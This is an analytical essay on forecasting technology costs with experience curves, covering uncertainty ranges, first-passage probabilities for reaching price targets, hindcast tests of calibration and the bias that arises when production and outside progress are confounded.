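Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, note that most experience-curve forecasts have been single lines with no estimate of error. They apply the accumulating-shock model to solar, wind, batteries and electrolysers (which make hydrogen from water), and carry the cost uncertainty through to the cost of the whole energy system. They compare three scenarios for how fast the world builds each technology, rather than drawing production at random. This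 separates the effect of policy from that of luck, but each range applies only if its scenario comes true.

Other applications stop much earlier. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Cost Reducing Adiabatic Compressed Air Energy Storage for Long Duration Energy Storage*, studied plants that store electricity by compressing air and keep the heat from compression to use when they release the air. They estimated a learning rate of 15% from projects of at least 10 megawatts. They then varied each cost at random by up to about 20% and refitted the curve many times. The middle 90% of the resulting learning rates ran from about 11 to 18%, or from about 10 to 20% when they varied the costs by 30%.

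This covers the first two steps of the list. It shows how much misreported costs could affect the slope, but not how much future costs could differ from the forecast. Yang and colleagues give single figures for future costs, $157 per kilowatt-hour of storage once the industry has installed 10 gigawatt-hours and $92 at 100 gigawatt-hours. If the $157 is right, their range of learning rates implies a cost between about $81 and $107 at 100 gigawatt-hours.

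Future shocks would widen this range considerably. A tenfold increase in cumulative capacity takes about ten years at 25% growth. If costs received an independent shock of only 10% in each of those years, the shocks alone would give a 90% range of roughly $55 to $155. The 10% figure is illustrative, because the industry is too young to have a reliable record. But a plant that needs a suitable cavern is unlikely to have steadier costs than a factory-made product.

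Yang and colleagues also assumed the 20% error, because they had no direct measure of how accurate the reported costs were. They mention one plant whose reported cost varies from $1,000 to $3,000 per kilowatt. Varying each cost independently also misses any error that projects share. If developers tend to understate the cost of plants they have yet to build, the most recent points on the curve are all too low, and the true learning rate is lower than the simulated rate. The choice of projects had a larger effect than any of this. Including the small early plants raised the learning rate from 15% to 33%. Yang and colleagues had good reasons to leave those plants out, but the simulation uses only the projects they kept, so it can't show the effect of that choice.

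Fusion power has no commercial plants yet, so there is no historical cost record to perturb. *Extension of the Fusion Power Plant Costing Standard* (Woodruff, Durham and colleagues, 2026) combines uncertainty about the learning curve with uncertainty about material prices and the maturity of each component. This covers more sources of uncertainty than varying the learning rate alone, but nobody can yet check the result against a completed series of plants.

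*Too cheap to meter?* (2026) derives its learning rates from published cost estimates. Its simulation pairs an estimate for a first fusion plant with one for a tenth plant, calculates the learning rate that connects them, and repeats this 10,000 times. Going from one plant to ten takes 3.3 doublings, so a tenth plant at half the cost of the first implies a learning rate of 19%. The spread of these rates measures how much the published estimates differ, so it would be narrow if most analysts had copied the same optimistic assumption, even if the actual cost of fusion were very uncertain.

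## What range of dates follows from a range of prices?

A price forecast with ranges can be used to estimate both whether the price will be at or below a target in a given year and when it will first reach that target. These estimates differ because a price can reach the target and then rise again, as it might in a silicon shortage. With solar's fitted values, the accumulating-shock model gives a price rise in about one year in five.

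Ecologists make the same distinction when they forecast animal numbers. *A comparison of population viability measures* counts the simulation runs in which a population is at or below a threshold at the end of a period, and separately counts those in which it dropped below the threshold at any time, even if it later recovered. A company that will buy solar modules in 2035 needs the probability that the price will be at or below its target that year. A government that will permanently end a subsidy as soon as modules reach a target price needs the probability that the price will have reached the target by a given date, even if it later rises.

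### The chance of being below the target in a given year

The price distribution gives the first probability directly. Let a = ln(c0/c*) be the distance to the target on the logarithmic scale, μ the expected yearly fall in the logarithm of the price, and V the forecast variance after τ years. Then

P(at or below target in year τ) = Φ((μτ − a)/√V)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. For a halving of solar module prices, a is 0.69. After ten years the expected fall is 1.21 and the standard deviation is 0.60, so the expected price is 0.86 standard deviations past the target. The chance of being at or below half of today's price is therefore about 80%.

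The table repeats this calculation for other years, and for slower growth in cumulative production.

| Years from now | Chance if cumulative production grows by 0.318 a year | Chance if it grows by 0.15 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14% | 4% |
| 5 | 41% | 14% |
| 8 | 70% | 31% |
| 10 | 80% | 41% |
| 15 | 93% | 59% |
| 20 | 97% | 71% |

The chance reaches 50% after 5.7 years at the historical growth rate and 12.2 years at the slower one, which matches the simple crossing formula. It reaches 90% after 13 years at the historical rate and 38 years at the slower one. The 38-year figure may be too pessimistic, because the model's yearly shocks don't shrink when growth slows.

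The target price can also change. Farmer and Lafond calculated the chance that solar modules become cheaper than a hypothetical competitor whose price starts at a third of theirs and has no trend. If the two prices move independently, the variance of the gap between them is the sum of their variances. The chance reaches 50% after about 11 years however volatile the competitor's price is, but it rises more slowly if that price is very volatile. With Farmer and Lafond's values, the chance after 15 years is about 66% against a fixed target and 62% against a competitor whose price is as volatile as solar's.

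### When does the price first touch the target?

Statisticians call the time at which a random process first reaches a given level its first-passage time, or first hitting time. *Threshold Regression for Survival Analysis* (Lee and Whitmore, 2006) reviews uses of first-passage times in medicine, engineering and economics. In one example model, the process is the distance between the positions of management and labour, and a strike ends when that distance first reaches zero.

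With steady production growth, the accumulating-shock model is a random walk with drift, where μ is the drift and σ the typical size of a yearly shock. If we treat the walk as continuous and know both μ and σ, the first-passage time follows an inverse Gaussian distribution, with density

f(t) = a / (σ√(2πt³)) × exp(−(a − μt)² / (2σ²t))

The name is slightly misleading. A normal (Gaussian) distribution describes where the walk will be at a fixed time, and the inverse Gaussian describes when it will first reach a fixed place. Its mean and standard deviation are

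mean = a/μ

standard deviation = √(aσ²/μ³)

For solar, a is 0.693, μ is 0.121 and σ is 0.145. The mean wait for the price to halve is 5.7 years, the same as in the simple crossing formula, and the standard deviation is about 2.9 years.

The distribution has a long right tail. Giner and Smyth (2016), in *statmod*, give a formula for its peak, which always comes before the mean. For the solar halving, the most likely time is about 4.0 years from now, the median is 5.1 and the mean is 5.7. The middle 90% runs from 2.4 to 11.3 years, so "5.7 years, give or take 2.9" understates how late the price might first reach the target.

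The chance of having touched the target by time t is

P(touched by t) = Φ((μt − a)/(σ√t)) + e^(2μa/σ²) × Φ(−(μt + a)/(σ√t))

*Confidence Intervals for Extinction Risk* (Hakoyama, 2025) uses the same formula for the chance that an animal population falls to a critical size. For prices, the first term is the chance that the price is below the target at time t, and the second is the chance that it has reached the target but is now back above it. For solar after 5.7 years, the first term is 50% and the second is about 9%. So if the price has halved at some point by then, there is roughly a one in six chance that it is back above the target.

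This calculation ignores autocorrelation. Multiplying the yearly variance by 1.37, as in the ten-year price forecast, roughly corrects for it. The mean stays at 5.7 years, but the standard deviation rises to about 3.4 years. Hakoyama makes a similar correction for short-run dependence and errors in population counts.

The continuous formula also includes brief dips that yearly prices would miss. In a walk with yearly steps, the first price at or below the target is on average about 11% below it, and the extra fall takes roughly another year. The first yearly price at or below half of today's therefore arrives after about 6.7 years on average. Comparisons between first-passage forecasts and annual data need to account for this difference.

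### Dividing by an uncertain trend

The calculations so far assume that the forecaster knows the trend exactly. In practice the trend is estimated, and with m yearly changes in the record, its standard error is σ/√m. For solar this is 0.145/√40, or 0.023, which gives a 95% interval for the yearly decline of 0.074 to 0.167. The halving time is ln 2 (0.693) divided by the yearly decline, so its range is 4.1 to 9.3 years.

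That range covers only the error in the trend. With future shocks and autocorrelation included, the 90% range for when the cost first reaches the target is about 2 to 14 years. It was 2.4 to 11.3 years when the trend was treated as certain, so most of the widening is at the late end.

If the interval for the trend includes zero, the date has no finite upper limit. The general result is Fieller's theorem, which the British statistician Edgar Fieller developed from the 1930s onwards to put confidence limits on a ratio of two uncertain averages. von Luxburg and Franz (2007), in *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios*, describe its three possible results. For a crossing date, the numerator is the distance to the target and the denominator is the trend:

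- If the trend is clearly different from zero, the interval has two finite ends, although it isn't symmetric around the estimate.
- If the trend could be zero but the target is clearly some distance away, the theorem rules out early dates but gives no latest date.
- If the trend could be zero and the price may already be at the target, the theorem may not rule out any date at all.

When the forecaster knows today's price and the target exactly, Fieller's method reduces to dividing the distance by each end of the trend interval, as in the solar example.

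Primary aluminium is an example of the second case. In Lafond and colleagues' data, its cost fell by an average of 2.2% a year over 39 years, with yearly shocks of about 8%. The standard error of the trend is 0.080/√38, or 0.013, so the 95% interval runs from a decline of 4.8% a year to a rise of 0.4%.

At the estimated trend, aluminium's cost halves in 31.5 years. The 95% interval for the halving time runs from about 14 years to never, because the interval for the trend includes rising costs. Aluminium's yearly cost changes are also positively autocorrelated, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

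A common shortcut hides this problem by treating the halving time itself as roughly normally distributed and calculating its standard error from the relative error in the trend. For aluminium, this gives a halving time of 31.5 years with a standard error of 18.6 years, and a 95% interval from −6 to 69 years. The negative lower limit is obviously wrong, but the upper limit is more dangerous because it looks reassuring. According to von Luxburg and Franz, any method that always gives finite limits for a ratio can miss its stated confidence level by an arbitrarily large amount.

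Lowering the confidence level can make the upper limit finite, but not very useful. An 80% interval for aluminium's halving time runs from about 18 to 140 years, while the upper limit at 95% is "never". A single published upper limit can therefore be quite misleading when the trend is weak.

Trends are often too weak to give a latest date. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 because a one-sided test found no significant improvement at the 10% level. Even an 80% interval would give no latest date for any of those 13. They kept primary aluminium, which has a p-value of 0.06 in a slightly longer version of the series. Judging by the p-values of the 53 technologies they kept, a 95% interval would give no latest date for primary aluminium and eight others. In total, 22 of the original 66 have records too noisy, too short or too flat to give a latest date at the 95% level.

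### Why a probability for each year is safer than a mean date

The mean first-passage time can't summarise the range of dates when the trend is uncertain, because it has no finite value. If the trend is exactly zero, the price will eventually reach the target, but the mean wait is infinite, as *On competing risk and degradation processes* points out. If the trend is upwards, the price may never reach the target.

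A normal distribution for the trend always includes some values at or near zero, and dividing by them makes the mean date infinite. This is true even for solar, although on these figures the chance that its underlying trend is flat or rising is well under one in ten thousand and hardly affects any of the yearly probabilities.

A simulation can hide this because it has to stop after a set number of years. For aluminium, with an autocorrelation of 0.19, the average wait among runs that reach half of today's cost is about 28 years if the simulation stops after 100 years, and about 45 years if it stops after 1,000. A longer simulation would give a higher average still, so the published "mean date" would depend on the simulation's length, which most readers never see.

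An average over only the runs that reach the target measures how quickly costs reach it when they do, but not how likely they are to reach it. Hakoyama gives a similar example of a growing population that starts at 100 times its critical size. The chance that it falls to that size within 50 years is less than 0.01%, but among the few such populations that ever fall that far, 66% do so within 50 years.

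Yearly probabilities don't have this problem. The table gives them for a halving of aluminium's cost, with the same autocorrelation.

| Years from now | Chance that aluminium costs half as much as today, or less |
|---|---|
| 10 | 8% |
| 20 | 31% |
| 30 | 48% |
| 50 | 66% |
| 100 | 80% |

The chance never rises above about 93%, however far ahead the forecast goes, because there is a 7% chance that the underlying trend is flat or upward. A 100-year forecast shouldn't be taken literally when it rests on 39 years of data. But the first few rows are usable, and a very slow trend can't distort them, because a cost that would halve in 500 years and one that would never halve both count as "not yet" in year 20.

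A median date is safer than a mean for the same reason. It exists whenever the chance of reaching the target eventually passes 50%, and very late dates don't affect it. But it doesn't show how quickly that chance rises. A forecast of "50% by year 30" could describe aluminium, with an 8% chance in year 10, or a much steadier technology with almost no chance of reaching the target that soon.

The yearly probabilities are estimates, and some are much more certain than others. The 80% chance for solar after ten years is an average over many possible trends. If the trend is at the slow end of its 95% interval, which allows for autocorrelation, the chance is 48%, and at the fast end it is 98%. The same interval gives a chance of 1% to 8% after two years and 92% to almost 100% after 30 years.

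Ecologists have argued for decades about whether probabilities like these are worth estimating. According to Hakoyama, Fieberg and Ellner concluded that forecasts are reliable only over a period 10 to 20% as long as the record. For solar's 40 yearly changes, that would be four to eight years. Hakoyama finds this too strict, because even a short record can show that a probability is very low or very high. For the Japanese eel, 64 years of harvest data gave narrow intervals for the extinction risk, all far below the levels that would class the species as threatened.

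From solar's record, we can say firmly that module prices are unlikely to halve within two years, and that they are very likely to halve within 30 if production keeps growing as before. We can say much less about the years in between, when the chance of halving is closest to 50% and a small change in the trend affects it most.

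## Have these forecast ranges held up against later prices?

The ranges have broadly held up, but the tests were easier than a real forecast. Researchers forecast the costs of more than 50 products from various past dates, using only the cost data available at the time, and compared the errors with those implied by the accumulating-shock model. The errors match once the model allows for autocorrelation. The tests were easier because most of the products' costs kept falling, and because the experience-curve forecasts used each industry's actual later production, which a real forecaster wouldn't know.

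### How a hindcast tests a range

To run a hindcast, a researcher fits the model to costs up to a past year, then compares its forecast with the later costs. Repeating this from every possible year turns one price record into many forecasts. This is a tougher test than checking how well the model fits past data, because adding terms to a formula always improves the fit but can easily make the forecasts worse.

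Forecast ranges are well calibrated if they contain the outcome as often as their stated probability implies. About five in a hundred independent 95% ranges should miss. Ranges must also be narrow enough to be useful, since enormous ranges will rarely miss.

Testers can also check the whole distribution instead of only its 95% range. For each forecast, they find the percentile at which the actual price fell. If the forecasts are well calibrated, about a tenth of the prices fall in each tenth of the distribution. Too many prices at both ends mean the ranges are too narrow, and too many at only one end mean the forecasts are biased.

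Hindcasts from the same record aren't independent. Forecasts made in 2000 and 2001 for the 2010 price share nine years of shocks, so if one misses badly, the other probably will too. Farmer and Lafond deal with this by simulating thousands of datasets in which their model is true. They run the same hindcasts on each to see how much the results vary by chance.

### Forecasts over one, three and six doublings

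*Forecasting technology costs via the Learning Curve* (Alberth, 2007) tested experience curves on 12 technologies, including solar modules, gas turbines, Brazilian ethanol, memory chips and the Ford Model T. Alberth fitted a line to the first two data points of each record and forecast the price after one to six more doublings of cumulative production. He then added the next data point and repeated the process. This produced up to 130 forecasts over one doubling, and a doubling typically took two to six years.

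The errors were roughly symmetrical in logarithms, and over one doubling their average was not statistically different from zero. Over six doublings, the average error was only about 5%, compared with the 74% price cut that a 20% learning rate would produce. However, only four technologies had records long enough to cover six doublings, and large errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average.

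The forecasts looked worse once Alberth converted them back into money. Actual prices were higher than forecast on average, and the bias grew with the forecast horizon. This happens because the mean of a lognormal price is higher than its median. His curves gave reasonable medians, but budgets based on them would have been too small on average.

Alberth also checked forecasts of the learning investment, which were much less accurate. For Brazilian ethanol, the forecast of the total investment did not come within a factor of ten until producers and their supporters had made about 70% of it. For combined-cycle gas plants, the investment forecast was at times wrong by a factor of ten or more, although the cost forecasts looked accurate. Over two doublings, or eight to nine years, the cost forecasts ranged from 18% below the actual cost of electricity to 10% above it. But that cost fell by only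 22% in the whole 16-year record, so a forecast of no change might have done about as well.

Longer records did not clearly improve the forecasts. Forecasts from the later part of the records were less biased, but their errors had a standard deviation about 50% larger. Giving recent years more weight also tended to reduce the bias and increase the scatter. Alberth treats the result on longer records as inconclusive because it depends heavily on which technologies are in the sample.

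### Six formulas and 62 technologies

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared the experience curve with five other forecasting formulas, using 10 to 39 years of records for each of 62 technologies. The five were an exponential trend over time, an experience curve with a one-year lag, a curve based on annual output instead of cumulative production, and two formulas that combined several of these variables.

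The experience curve gave the most accurate forecasts, with the time trend close behind. The curve based on annual output was slightly less accurate over short horizons, which suggests that accumulated experience adds some predictive information beyond the current scale of production. Because the difference was small, though, economies of scale may explain much of what the experience curve predicts.

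Extra variables made the forecasts worse. A formula with both time and cumulative production fitted past costs well but forecast so erratically that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. Another formula, which combined annual and cumulative production, lost accuracy over long horizons. When time and production rise together, a regression has little basis for separating their effects, and getting the split wrong can cause large errors when the forecast extends beyond the data.

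Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas. A forecaster therefore gains little from a more sophisticated formula and needs an error range that reflects how erratic the particular technology's prices are.

Nagy and colleagues used fixed trend lines, which tend to do worse over short horizons than models in which shocks accumulate. Their solar forecast starts with a sudden drop because recent prices were above the line.

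### Are the ranges the right width?

Farmer and Lafond tested the ranges with hindcasts. For each of 53 technologies, they fitted the time trend to six years of costs, which give five yearly changes, and forecast up to 20 years ahead. They then moved the window forward a year and repeated this, making 6,391 forecasts in total. Six years is far less than a forecaster would normally use, but a short window leaves more later data to test the forecasts against.

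To pool products as different as milk and memory chips, the researchers divided each error by the size the model predicted for it. Errors grew with the horizon much as the formula implies, but without autocorrelation the model predicted squared errors only about half as large as the real ones. An autocorrelation of 0.25, close to the average they measured in the individual records, was still too low. Their tests rejected that value but did not reject 0.63.

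The value 0.63 fits well partly because Farmer and Lafond chose it to match the size of these same errors. But one value had to fit all 20 horizons, and matching the overall size of the errors didn't guarantee the right share of large and small ones. They also found that fitting trends to more years of data, up to 17, reduced the errors roughly as the formula predicts. This is good evidence that trends are usually stable enough for old data to be worth keeping.

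Lafond and colleagues ran the same kind of test on experience curves for 51 products, again with six-year windows and horizons of up to 20 years. They used an autocorrelation of 0.19 and found the errors compatible with the model. The value that best matched the errors was about 0.4, but it varied with the length of the window and the horizon. They take this as a sign that the model isn't quite right.

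The table shows how much this choice affects calibration, measured as the share of outcomes that a nominal 95% range would contain. The shares come from the approximate variance formula for long records.

| True autocorrelation | Forecaster assumes 0 | Forecaster assumes 0.19 | Forecaster assumes 0.63 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 98% | 99% |
| 0.19 | 91% | 95% | 98% |
| 0.4 | 87% | 92% | 96% |
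| 0.63 | 84% | 90% | 95% |

For a typical product, then, using the wrong value turns a 95% range into roughly a 90% range, an error small enough not to matter for most plans. Using the same value for every product is a more serious problem. In Lafond and colleagues' data, the estimates run from −1 to 1. Taken at face value, the estimate for hard disk drives, −0.57, would make a range based on 0.19 about three times too wide (on the logarithmic scale), while the estimate for one type of polyethylene, 0.91, would make it about 20% too narrow. A pooled test can't detect this, because ranges that are too wide for some products and too narrow for others can look correct on average.

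A shared value is probably still the better choice for products with short records, but it may make solar's ranges somewhat too wide.

The evidence is also narrower than the number of forecasts suggests, because a long record allows many more hindcasts than a short one. By Farmer and Lafond's counting rule, the 79-year record for milk supplies 1,270 of the 6,391 forecasts, and six technologies together supply more than half. At a 20-year horizon, only nine technologies are left, and milk supplies 54 of the 121 forecasts. Giving every technology equal weight didn't change Farmer and Lafond's results qualitatively, but a 20-year range for a new energy technology still rests on very few comparable cases.

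### Why does knowing future production help so little?

Lafond and colleagues' test favored the experience curve unfairly, because its forecasts used the true cumulative production for every future year, while the time trend's used only past costs. Even so, the experience curve did only slightly better, mostly at the longest horizons, where there were few forecasts to compare.

By Sahal's identity, the two models give the same forecast when cumulative production grows steadily, and in these records it nearly always did. Lafond and colleagues derive an approximate formula for how much a running total smooths out erratic output:

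σ_x² ≈ σ_q² tanh(g/2)

Here g is the average yearly growth in the logarithm of output, σ_q is the typical size of the fluctuations in that growth, and σ_x is the same measure for cumulative production. If output grows by about 10% a year, the growth of cumulative production fluctuates only about a fifth as much as the growth of output. A recession that is obvious in a factory's sales barely shows in its cumulative production, so knowing about it in advance hardly improves the cost forecast.

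By contrast, the 2008 journal version of Alberth's study found the experience curve "vastly superior" to a time trend, according to Lafond and colleagues. They note that his method and data differed from theirs, and both differences probably favoured the experience curve. He measured horizons in doublings rather than years, and his 12 technologies included some with very uneven growth, such as laser diodes.

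Alberth's treatment of early production may also have mattered. He used most of his data without adjustment, whereas Lafond and colleagues added an estimate of what each industry had made before its record began. Suppose output grows by 10% a year and the count of cumulative production starts at zero. The total then more than doubles in the second year but grows by only 17% in the tenth. With Lafond and colleagues' correction, it grows by 10% every year. If cost follows the unadjusted total, a time trend fitted to the early years will badly overestimate later progress. The correction removes much of the variation in growth that would make the two models distinguishable in a test.

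These tests use the production that actually occurred, so they don't test a complete forecast of a crossing date. A planner in 2010 had to guess how many solar modules the world would make by 2020. Alberth's paper makes the same point, that the curve shows the investment needed to reach break-even but not when break-even will come. Farmer and Lafond's test comes closer because the time trend needs no production figures, but they scored prices in given years, not the date when a price first reached a target.

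Guesses about future production have been both too high and too low. Alberth reports that some early experience-curve forecasts for solar missed partly because they assumed that recent growth, sometimes as high as 50% a year, would continue when it didn't. More recent guesses have been too low. Kim (2025) finds in *Scaling Solar* that solar adoption has exceeded expectations at every stage. A hindcast of crossing dates would have to include these errors, so its ranges would need to be wider than those that have held up against later prices.

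### Models against experts

The usual alternative to extrapolating a trend is to ask specialists. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) tested both approaches on six energy technologies in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*. They used four statistical models, based on either time or deployment, to generate forecasts from various past years, then compared these and the experts' ranges with actual costs in 2019. No forecast extended more than ten years ahead.

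The models' 90% ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. The models' medians were also closer to the actual cost for five of the six technologies, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an account of the study from CMCC, an Italian climate research centre. The experts had been overconfident, and in a separate set of forecasts for 2030 they again generally gave narrower ranges than the models.

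Both groups were too pessimistic, with median forecasts above the actual cost for five of the six technologies. Meng and colleagues think the likely cause was structural change across the energy sector, driven by widespread policies and by social and market forces. If so, one cause moved several costs at once, and the six results count as fewer than six independent tests. Even if the results were independent, at least five of six unbiased forecasts would miss in the same direction about one time in five. The study is therefore stronger evidence of experts giving ranges that are too narrow than of experience curves being generally too cautious.

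Farmer and Lafond, who covered a longer period and more products, found no significant bias in forecasts up to 11 years ahead. At longer horizons the bias reversed, with costs falling slightly more slowly than forecast. Experts aren't always pessimistic either. Farmer and Lafond cite work showing that forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by about a factor of three for several decades.

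Large models of the energy system did worse than either group on solar. Way and colleagues found that the models' projections for 2010 to 2020 had solar costs falling by 2.6% a year, when the real decline was around 15%. Over ten years, costs would fall by 23% at the projected rate and by about 80% at the real one. Many of these models also include a minimum cost, and real prices have repeatedly fallen below it.

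Experts may be more useful for judging a technology's characteristics than its future cost. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a 2024 method by Sievert and others in which experts rate how complex and customised a technology's parts are, and these ratings are used to assign it learning rates from similar technologies. For solar modules, onshore wind and solar thermal power, the resulting ranges overlapped with 83 to 100% of actual costs. The method is promising for technologies with no price record, although a test on three well-known technologies is limited evidence.

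### Solar prices since the forecasts

Lafond and colleagues published a range for solar module prices up to 2025, but checking it takes some care because similar price series can measure different things. Their prices are worldwide averages, adjusted for US inflation. The long series in Our World in Data's *Solar photovoltaic module price* (2025) uses similar sources up to 2009, then switches to benchmark prices for modules sold in Europe. A trade barrier or a glut in European warehouses could move that benchmark without changing the world average. The September 2026 update to the Our World in Data series also changes the units from 2024 to 2025 dollars, which raises every figure slightly.

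Comparing percentage falls within one series avoids most of these problems. According to Inside Climate News' *The Researcher Who Wrote the Book on How Solar Got Cheap*, the global average module price has fallen by 75% since 2017. Lafond and colleagues' published values, applied to the period from 2017 to 2025, give a median forecast of 38% of the 2017 price, with a 95% range of 14% to 106%. The actual price, 25% of its 2017 level, is at about the 21st percentile of that forecast. If the 75% isn't adjusted for inflation, the real price is nearer 20% of its 2017 level, at about the 10th percentile.

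So the price was inside the range and below the median, even though production was growing more slowly than the forecast assumed. In 2025, total solar capacity grew by about 30%, compared with 37% in the forecast. The forecast held up, but this was a fairly weak test because even an unchanged price would have been inside the range. One outcome for one product also can't show whether 95% is the right probability for the range.

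The European module targets are easier to compare with later prices. Farmer and Lafond give a world average price of $0.82 per watt in 2013, from the same family of market surveys as the 2006 price used to assess the targets. At that assessment's exchange rate of $1.25 to the euro, this is €0.66, or about €0.58 after removing inflation since 2006. The industry therefore beat both 2013 targets (€1.0 and €0.8) and reached the 2020 target (€0.75) about seven years early.

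It has almost certainly passed the 2030 targets of €0.4 and €0.3 as well. Even if prices had not changed between 2013 and 2017, a 75% fall since then would bring them to about $0.21, or €0.16 at the same exchange rate.

This doesn't mean that the experience curve predicted the 2013 price accurately. If we start from the 2006 price, use the fitted learning rate of 20.6% and let cumulative production grow at solar's long-run average, the curve gives about $1.09 per watt for 2013, in 2006 dollars. The real price was about $0.73, a third lower. The end of the silicon shortage and faster building both helped. A single-line forecast would have looked badly wrong, whereas the accumulating-shock model gives a 95% range of about $0.41 to $2.90, which includes the real price comfortably. (That range uses shock sizes measured partly after 2006, so it isn't a true hindcast.)

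Forecasts of solar electricity costs are harder to check. In 2013, Nagy and colleagues forecast that power from household systems would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020 and 2 cents in 2030, with large plants at about two-thirds of the household cost. Interpolating gives roughly 2.3 cents for large plants in 2025. The International Renewable Energy Agency's *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (2026) puts the worldwide average at 4.4 cents, unchanged from 2024, or around 3 cents in 2009 dollars. The comparison is rough because the forecast came from a different price series. But it makes sense that electricity came in higher against its forecast than modules did, since cheap modules do little to reduce the cost of land, labour and finance.

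### Which products are in the tests?

All four hindcasts favour technologies that succeeded. Alberth chose technologies that were still growing and, except for nuclear power, had enough data to forecast at least three doublings. He acknowledges that all of them had some success. Nagy and colleagues needed at least ten unbroken years of both cost and production data, which failed products seldom have. Lafond and colleagues took their data from published experience curves and warn of a strong sample bias, because researchers are more likely to plot a curve for a product whose costs are falling.

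Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 technologies for lack of significant improvement, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose by an average of 13% a year in logarithmic terms. This filter uses data from after the forecast date, so a forecaster at the time couldn't have applied it. A technology that started badly and improved later would stay in, but one that improved for ten years and then got more expensive could be dropped, which would also remove the bad forecasts based on its first ten years.

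The effect of these exclusions on the ranges is hard to estimate. Some of the excluded technologies had flat, noisy costs, and the model might have handled them well by forecasting little change with a wide range. Costs are more likely to fall outside the range when a trend reverses. Farmer and Lafond repeated their test 10,000 times with a random half of the technologies and got similar results, but this doesn't remove the bias because every half came from the same biased sample.

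The sample is also narrow, since 39 of the 53 technologies are chemicals, plastics or metals. Many of their records come from a Boston Consulting Group book published in 1972 and stop just before the 1973 oil crisis, which sharply raised energy and raw material costs for much of the chemical industry. The hindcasts for those products therefore do not cover the largest cost shock of the period.

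## Which errors does a statistical range leave out?

A statistical range covers random error within a model. For example, the accumulating-shock range for solar modules allows for an imprecise slope estimate and future price shocks, but it depends on the assumption that one constant exponent links price to cumulative production. If that assumption is wrong, more data may only narrow the range around the wrong price.

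The range covers some kinds of model error. The experience curve has no term for silicon shortages or price wars, but both moved past prices, so they increase the measured size of the yearly shocks. This is partly why the ranges were reliable in hindcasts. The ranges are much less reliable when the future differs systematically from the past record, for instance because a government speeds up production or a material that was once a small part of the cost becomes most of it.

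### Does production make things cheaper?

A government that subsidises solar panels to bring down their price assumes that production lowers cost. But cheaper products also sell better, so falling costs raise production. Costs can also fall for reasons unrelated to production, such as a better material from another industry. Nordhaus argues that the usual regression wrongly counts both of these as effects of experience.

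Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, restate his argument as a small model. Suppose outside progress lowers the logarithm of cost by p a year, and experience lowers it by b times r, where r is the yearly growth in the logarithm of cumulative production. The total yearly decline is

μ = p + b r

Demand grows by d a year for reasons unrelated to price. It also grows by ε times the decline in cost, where ε measures how strongly buyers respond to price:

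r = d + ε μ

Here output and cumulative production grow at the same steady rate. An analyst who fits an experience curve to this industry is in effect dividing μ by r. Solving the two equations gives

fitted exponent = b + p/r = (p + b d) / (d + ε p)

The fitted exponent is too high by p/r. Outside progress causes this error, and the response of demand makes that progress hard to detect, because production rises whenever cost falls. Without outside progress, the fit is correct however strongly buyers respond to price.

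In the extreme case, production has no effect on cost, and demand grows only because the product gets cheaper. Then b and d are both zero, and the fitted exponent is 1/ε. If a 1% price cut raises sales by 3%, the analyst finds an exponent of 0.33 and reports a learning rate of 21%, when the true rate is zero.

Real cases are harder to diagnose. In the solar record used for the ten-year forecasts, prices fell by 0.121 a year while cumulative production grew by 0.318. The table shows three explanations that match those figures equally well, and how long the price would take to halve under each.

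| Cause of the past price decline | True learning rate | Years to halve if growth stays at 0.318 | If growth drops to 0.15 | If growth doubles to 0.636 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experience only | 23% | 5.7 | 12.2 | 2.9 |
| Half experience, half outside progress | 12% | 5.7 | 7.8 | 3.8 |
| Outside progress only | 0% | 5.7 | 5.7 | 5.7 |

If production keeps growing as before, the forecaster doesn't need to know what caused past price declines. But if a government pays for one extra doubling of cumulative production, the price could fall by 23%, by 12% or not at all, depending on the cause of those declines.

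Adding a time trend to the regression to account for outside progress rarely helps, because time and cumulative production usually rise together. According to Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, some of Nordhaus's estimates changed by more than a factor of ten when he added a trend.

Research spending causes a similar problem. Ouassou, Straus and colleagues (2021), in *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization*, point out that a curve based only on production includes the benefits of research in its learning rate. The curve can forecast well if research and production keep growing together, but it could be too optimistic if a government cuts its research budget to pay for more subsidies.

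### What wartime production shows

Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer used data from the Second World War to separate the effect of experience from that of outside progress. American military orders depended mainly on events at the front, not on price, and an official review board wrote in 1943 that in war "the criterion is not low costs but victory". Orders also rose steeply and then fell, so cumulative production didn't follow a smooth trend. Ford's output of one armoured car peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and fell sharply by the following spring, but the labour needed per car kept falling.

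They assembled three datasets and estimated the effect of cumulative production in each, first alone and then alongside a steady monthly trend. The table shows their exponents converted into learning rates.

| Wartime data | Learning rate without a time trend | Learning rate with a time trend | Share of the cost decline due to the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour per unit, 152 series for aircraft, ships and vehicles | 16% | 14% | 33% |
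| Unit costs of 523 military products | 7% | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices in seven branches of the War Department | 12% | 7% | 54% |

They conclude that experience and outside progress contributed roughly equally. So production does lower costs, and cheaper products selling better doesn't fully explain the apparent effect of experience. But Nordhaus is right about the direction of the bias, since leaving out the trend raises the estimated learning rate in all three datasets.

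The contract prices are the weakest evidence. When Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer gave each branch its own trend, the effect of experience disappeared, although the errors were too large to rule out their main estimate. They also left out the branch that bought common goods such as clothing, whose prices rose. For the unit costs and the contract prices, they had to estimate how much industry produced before the war. Other plausible estimates raise the share of outside progress to at most about 70%.

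The surge in orders may have caused part of the "outside" trend. In the labour data the trend amounts to 2.2% a month, or about 23% a year, which is far too fast for ordinary background progress. Factories were also getting new machinery and federal research was expanding, but there were no monthly figures for research on each product. If the orders caused some of that investment, demand lowered costs by more than the learning rate implies. But the missing research data could also inflate the estimated effects of both experience and the trend.

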